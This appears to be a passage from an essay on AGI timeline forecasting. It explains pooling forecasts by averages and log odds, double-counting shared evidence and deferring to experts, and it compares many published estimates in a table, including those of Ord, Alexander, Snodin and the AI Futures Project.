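Ana's weakly held credence of 10% differs from a credence that spans a range. She would pay 9 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the event happens, but would refuse to pay 11. Someone whose credence is 1% to 18% has no settled view on whether to buy at either price.

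Informative evidence can widen an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities. If evidence is six times as likely when AGI is near as when it is not, a range of 1% to 18% becomes 5.7% to 57%, which is three times as wide in percentage points. A range from 0% to 100% would never narrow. For most purposes it is more useful to give one number and say how far it might move in the next year.

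### Averaging three forecasts

Suppose three people give AGI a 12%, 20% and 80% chance of arriving by 2036. The simplest way to pool these is to average them, which gives 37.3%.

Another way is to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds are 0.136, 0.25 and 4, and their natural logarithms are −1.99, −1.39 and 1.39. The average is −0.66, which converts back to a probability of 34.0%.

The two methods give similar results here, but they can differ greatly when one forecaster is nearly certain. If the 12% were 0.01%, the average of the probabilities would fall to 33%, while the average of the log odds would fall to 4.4%. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the log-odds result 0%, whatever the other forecasters said.

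One advantage of pooling forecasts by log odds is that the result is the same whether shared evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose all three forecasters then see evidence that is six times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not. Their probabilities rise to 45%, 60% and 96%. Pooling these new figures by log odds gives 75.5%, and so does updating the old pooled figure of 34%. With plain averages, the new figures give 67%, but updating the old average of 37.3% gives 78%.

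Plain averaging makes more sense for someone who thinks one of the three is right and can't tell which. It is also safer when a group includes people who hold extreme views for weak reasons. The median, here 20%, is unaffected by how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are. Adamczewski is far more confident that surveys should show the whole range of answers than that they should use the median.

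### Counting the same evidence once

Averaging can also move an estimate too little. Suppose three people start at 10%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is near. Each moves to 25%, so their average is 25%. But if the pieces are independent, someone who knows all three should multiply the original odds by 27 and reach 75%. If all three read the same report, the answer is still 25%.

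AGI forecasts are much closer to the second case. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in August Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of dating the Automated Coder gave nearly the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three. The update says the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Kokotajlo also lengthened one input, the doubling time of coding uplift, partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

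The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, mostly defers to the same group and favors Lifland's later dates. Pooling the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Alexander as if they were independent therefore counts some judgments several times.

News coverage can hide the same problem. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. METR's report on Anthropic had come out shortly before. If most of those experts changed their minds because of it, their new views add little evidence beyond the report itself.

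A crude remedy is to first pool the estimates of people who share the same evidence, then pool the group estimates. If a fourth person joins the three above and also says 80%, after reading the same report as the person who already said 80%, the plain average rises to 48%. Treating those two people as one group keeps it at 37%.

### Deferring to experts

Other people have evidence and skills that any one forecaster lacks, and the average of a crowd usually beats most of its members. Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that when a forecaster disagrees with someone equally well informed, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. A forecaster who gives a narrow range of dates must think that such people are hardly ever right.

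The main difficulty is deciding who the experts are. The 69-year gap between AI researchers' answers to two similar questions suggests that many of them have no considered view to defer to. Company leaders have been more accurate recently, but they profit from optimism. Short-term track records don't identify the experts either, since Epoch AI's comparison for 2025 favoured neither early nor late dates.

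Deference also causes a problem for everyone else. If forecasters all report the average of what they have heard, their agreement adds no information, and one early mistake can spread through the group. They can avoid this by publishing two estimates, one made before they considered other people's views and one made after.

Taking other views seriously should usually widen a forecast at both ends. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay reported that deference had made their distribution a little wider and its median later, but had also raised their probability of very early dates.

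Forecasters who doubt their own models often adjust in only one direction. In August Brendan Halstead, a member of Lifland's group, lowered his model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, but the surprise that came three months later pointed to earlier dates.

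### Ord, Alexander and Snodin

Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement with a broad distribution, and points out that individual forecasters already have one. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable approach. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. By March 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's had moved earlier.

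His own forecast has a median of 2038 and gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress, so it is harder to achieve than strong AGI. The argument for a broad forecast is persuasive for someone who can't judge the evidence directly, but weaker for someone who can, because disagreement among experts is a reason for doubt only if their reasons are about equally good.

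Alexander's forecast in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) is earlier. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, and that its remaining faults, such as confusion and poor awareness of its situation, are shrinking about as fast as METR's time horizon is growing. He puts the remaining 25% after 2045 mostly because he might be fundamentally wrong.

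These figures assume no catastrophe and no international pause. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable, so his unconditional dates should be later. The figures also describe what AI could do rather than how much it will be used. He thinks there is only an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

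His numbers show how quickly a borrowed forecast can go out of date. In November the group he defers to gave a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. TED-AI is a higher standard than his, so anyone still deferring to the group should have moved from 25% to at least 35%.

Ben Snodin, who claimed no special expertise, spent about 40 hours on an estimate in the early 2020s and published every step. He built one forecast from his own reasoning and another from other people's forecasts, including Davidson's framework, Kokotajlo's dates and a 2016 survey. He then listed biases that might affect the forecasts and shifted the second one later by seven years, but applied this correction to only half of its weight. His final estimate, weighted 20% to his own reasoning and 80% to other people's, gave a 7% chance of AGI by 2030, 25% by 2050 and 43% by 2100.

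Most of the criticism was of one step, Snodin's estimate of a 57% chance that AGI would not change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He got this by multiplying a 90% chance of no global catastrophe, a 70% chance of no extraordinary growth and a 90% chance of no other great change. A reader replied that even 10% would be a stretch, because factories could produce intelligent workers and those workers could improve the factories. Snodin accepted that his definition of AGI, which covered only "a significant fraction of cognitive tasks", was weaker than his critics'.

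Another reader noticed that he deferred heavily on dates but hardly at all on this question. If this was a mistake, it had a limited effect, because his own reasoning had only a fifth of the weight. Even doubling the probability of transformative AI from that reasoning would have raised the final figure by only a fifth of that probability's original value. He said himself that the choice of whose forecasts to include mattered much more.

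### Every method at the same three dates

The table assumes a constant hazard between the dates given in each of the three personal forecasts. Snodin's row also removes the chance of AGI before the end of 2026.

| Estimate | Made in | Milestone | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 2026 | AGI, undefined | 12% | 22% | 41% |
| Davidson's framework, central mix | 2021, updated to 2026 | Any cognitive task | 4% | 7% | 13% |
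| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 2023 | Cheap AI for nearly all work | Under 0.4% | 5% | 34% |
| Benson-Tilsen | 2023 | AGI | 3–10% | 17% | 50% |
| Erdil | 2026 | Full automation | 42% | 60% | 88% |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Over 10% | 34% | 67% |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| Time horizons, invented weights | 2026 | Month-long tasks in slow fields | 40% | 65% | 85% |
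| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 62% | 74% | 92% |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 59–78% | 75–87% | 95–97% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | HLMI | 31% | 49% | 67% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | FAOL | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 16% | 33% | 68% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | 22% | 38% | 67% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Over 90% of roles | 67% | 91% | Over 99% |
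| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 7% | 17% | 56% |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | Demanding Turing test | 36% | 53% | 71% |
| Manifold | 2025 | AGI | 50% | – | – |
| Metaculus | Mid-2026 | General AI, with a robot | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Snodin | Early 2020s | Many cognitive tasks | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 44% | 57% | 75% |
| Alexander | June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 56% | 77% | 96% |
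| Forum commenter | 2026 | AGI | Under 0.01% by 2035 | – | – |

Averaging the whole column would be a mistake because several rows share evidence and others are long out of date. A few pairs of rows show why the estimates differ, and the fairest way to compare them is as odds.

Changing the definition from high-level machine intelligence to full automation of labor cut the odds for 2036 by a factor of about 4.5. Cotra's odds changed by a similar factor, rising up to fivefold between her 2020 and 2022 forecasts.

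The choice of respondents matters more. The AI safety leaders gave odds for 2036 about eleven times as high as the LEAP experts did only a few months later, even though the leaders' definition also covered physical jobs.

The largest difference between the estimates comes from the evidence they use. The AI Futures Project relies almost entirely on how good AI is, which Davidson's framework leaves out. The group's odds are more than thirty times as high as Davidson's, though it also assumes that nobody slows AI down. Most of the disagreement about 2036 is therefore over how much can be inferred about other work from recent progress in software, mathematics and AI research. The 2026 forecasts that use current evidence put the probability of AGI by 2076 between 67% and over 99%, so they differ much less on whether AGI will arrive than on when.

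### What a near-zero figure would need

The forum commenter gave three main reasons for putting the probability of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000: most AI experts disagree with the forum's view of AGI, famous researchers stress the need for new ideas, and *AI 2027* relies on its authors' guesses. These are reasons to doubt a high probability, but they fall far short of justifying one below 1 in 10,000. The LEAP experts also disagree with the forum's most bullish members, yet they still gave AGI about a 16% chance by 2036.

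A person's probability for AGI must account for the chance that their argument is wrong. Suppose someone is 99% sure of an argument that rules out AGI by 2035, and would give AGI a 10% chance if the argument failed. Their probability is then 0.1%, ten times the commenter's limit of 0.01%. They would have to be 99.9% sure of the argument to get down to that limit. Another critic, in 2025, gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance within seven years and was over 95% confident in that figure. These numbers are consistent only if AGI has less than a 2% chance in the remaining 5% of cases, where the critic is wrong.

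That critic thought language models would not lead to AGI and that a new approach could not get from its first paper to AGI in seven years. One reply was that language models had gone from an obscure paper in 2018 to solving Mathematical Olympiad problems in about that time. The critic answered, correctly, that this was still not AGI. AGI from a brand-new method within seven years still looks unlikely, but the exchange doesn't show that the chance is below one in a thousand, and it isn't evidence against AGI from existing methods.

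Estimates of very small probabilities are also unusually sensitive to wording. In the 750,000-fold effect that Bouchard cites, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million.

A near-zero probability can be reasonable when someone knows which steps remain and how long they take. Nobody expects a large dam to open next year if construction hasn't started. For AGI, the equivalent would be a proven physical limit, or a ban that every capable country had joined and could verify. Without either, the lowest probabilities the evidence supports for AGI by 2036 are around 1%, near the bottom of Davidson's range. Arriving at them requires ignoring everything AI has learned to do since 1956.

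### What a near-certain figure would need

In February 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". To be nearly certain of so early a date, someone must think every serious obstacle is unlikely, including a chip shortage, a missing ability and a deliberate pause. Suppose they give AGI a 99% chance of arriving by 2036 if there is no pause, but see a 20% chance of a pause that starts before AGI and lasts beyond that year. Their overall probability can't be much above 79%.

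Fifty years allows many more attempts to build AGI, but also more disasters that could prevent it. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause, bioweapons, nuclear war and social decline would each have a 5% chance of destroying civilisation, or about 14% together. His dates imply about a 23% chance that AGI has not arrived by 2046. If the same risks applied from 2046 to 2076, they alone could leave up to a 3% chance that nobody was able to build it. The possibility of a lasting ban, or of a missing idea that is very hard to find, would add to that. The AI safety leaders' "over 99%" for 2076 is only an extrapolation, and probably few of them would defend it.
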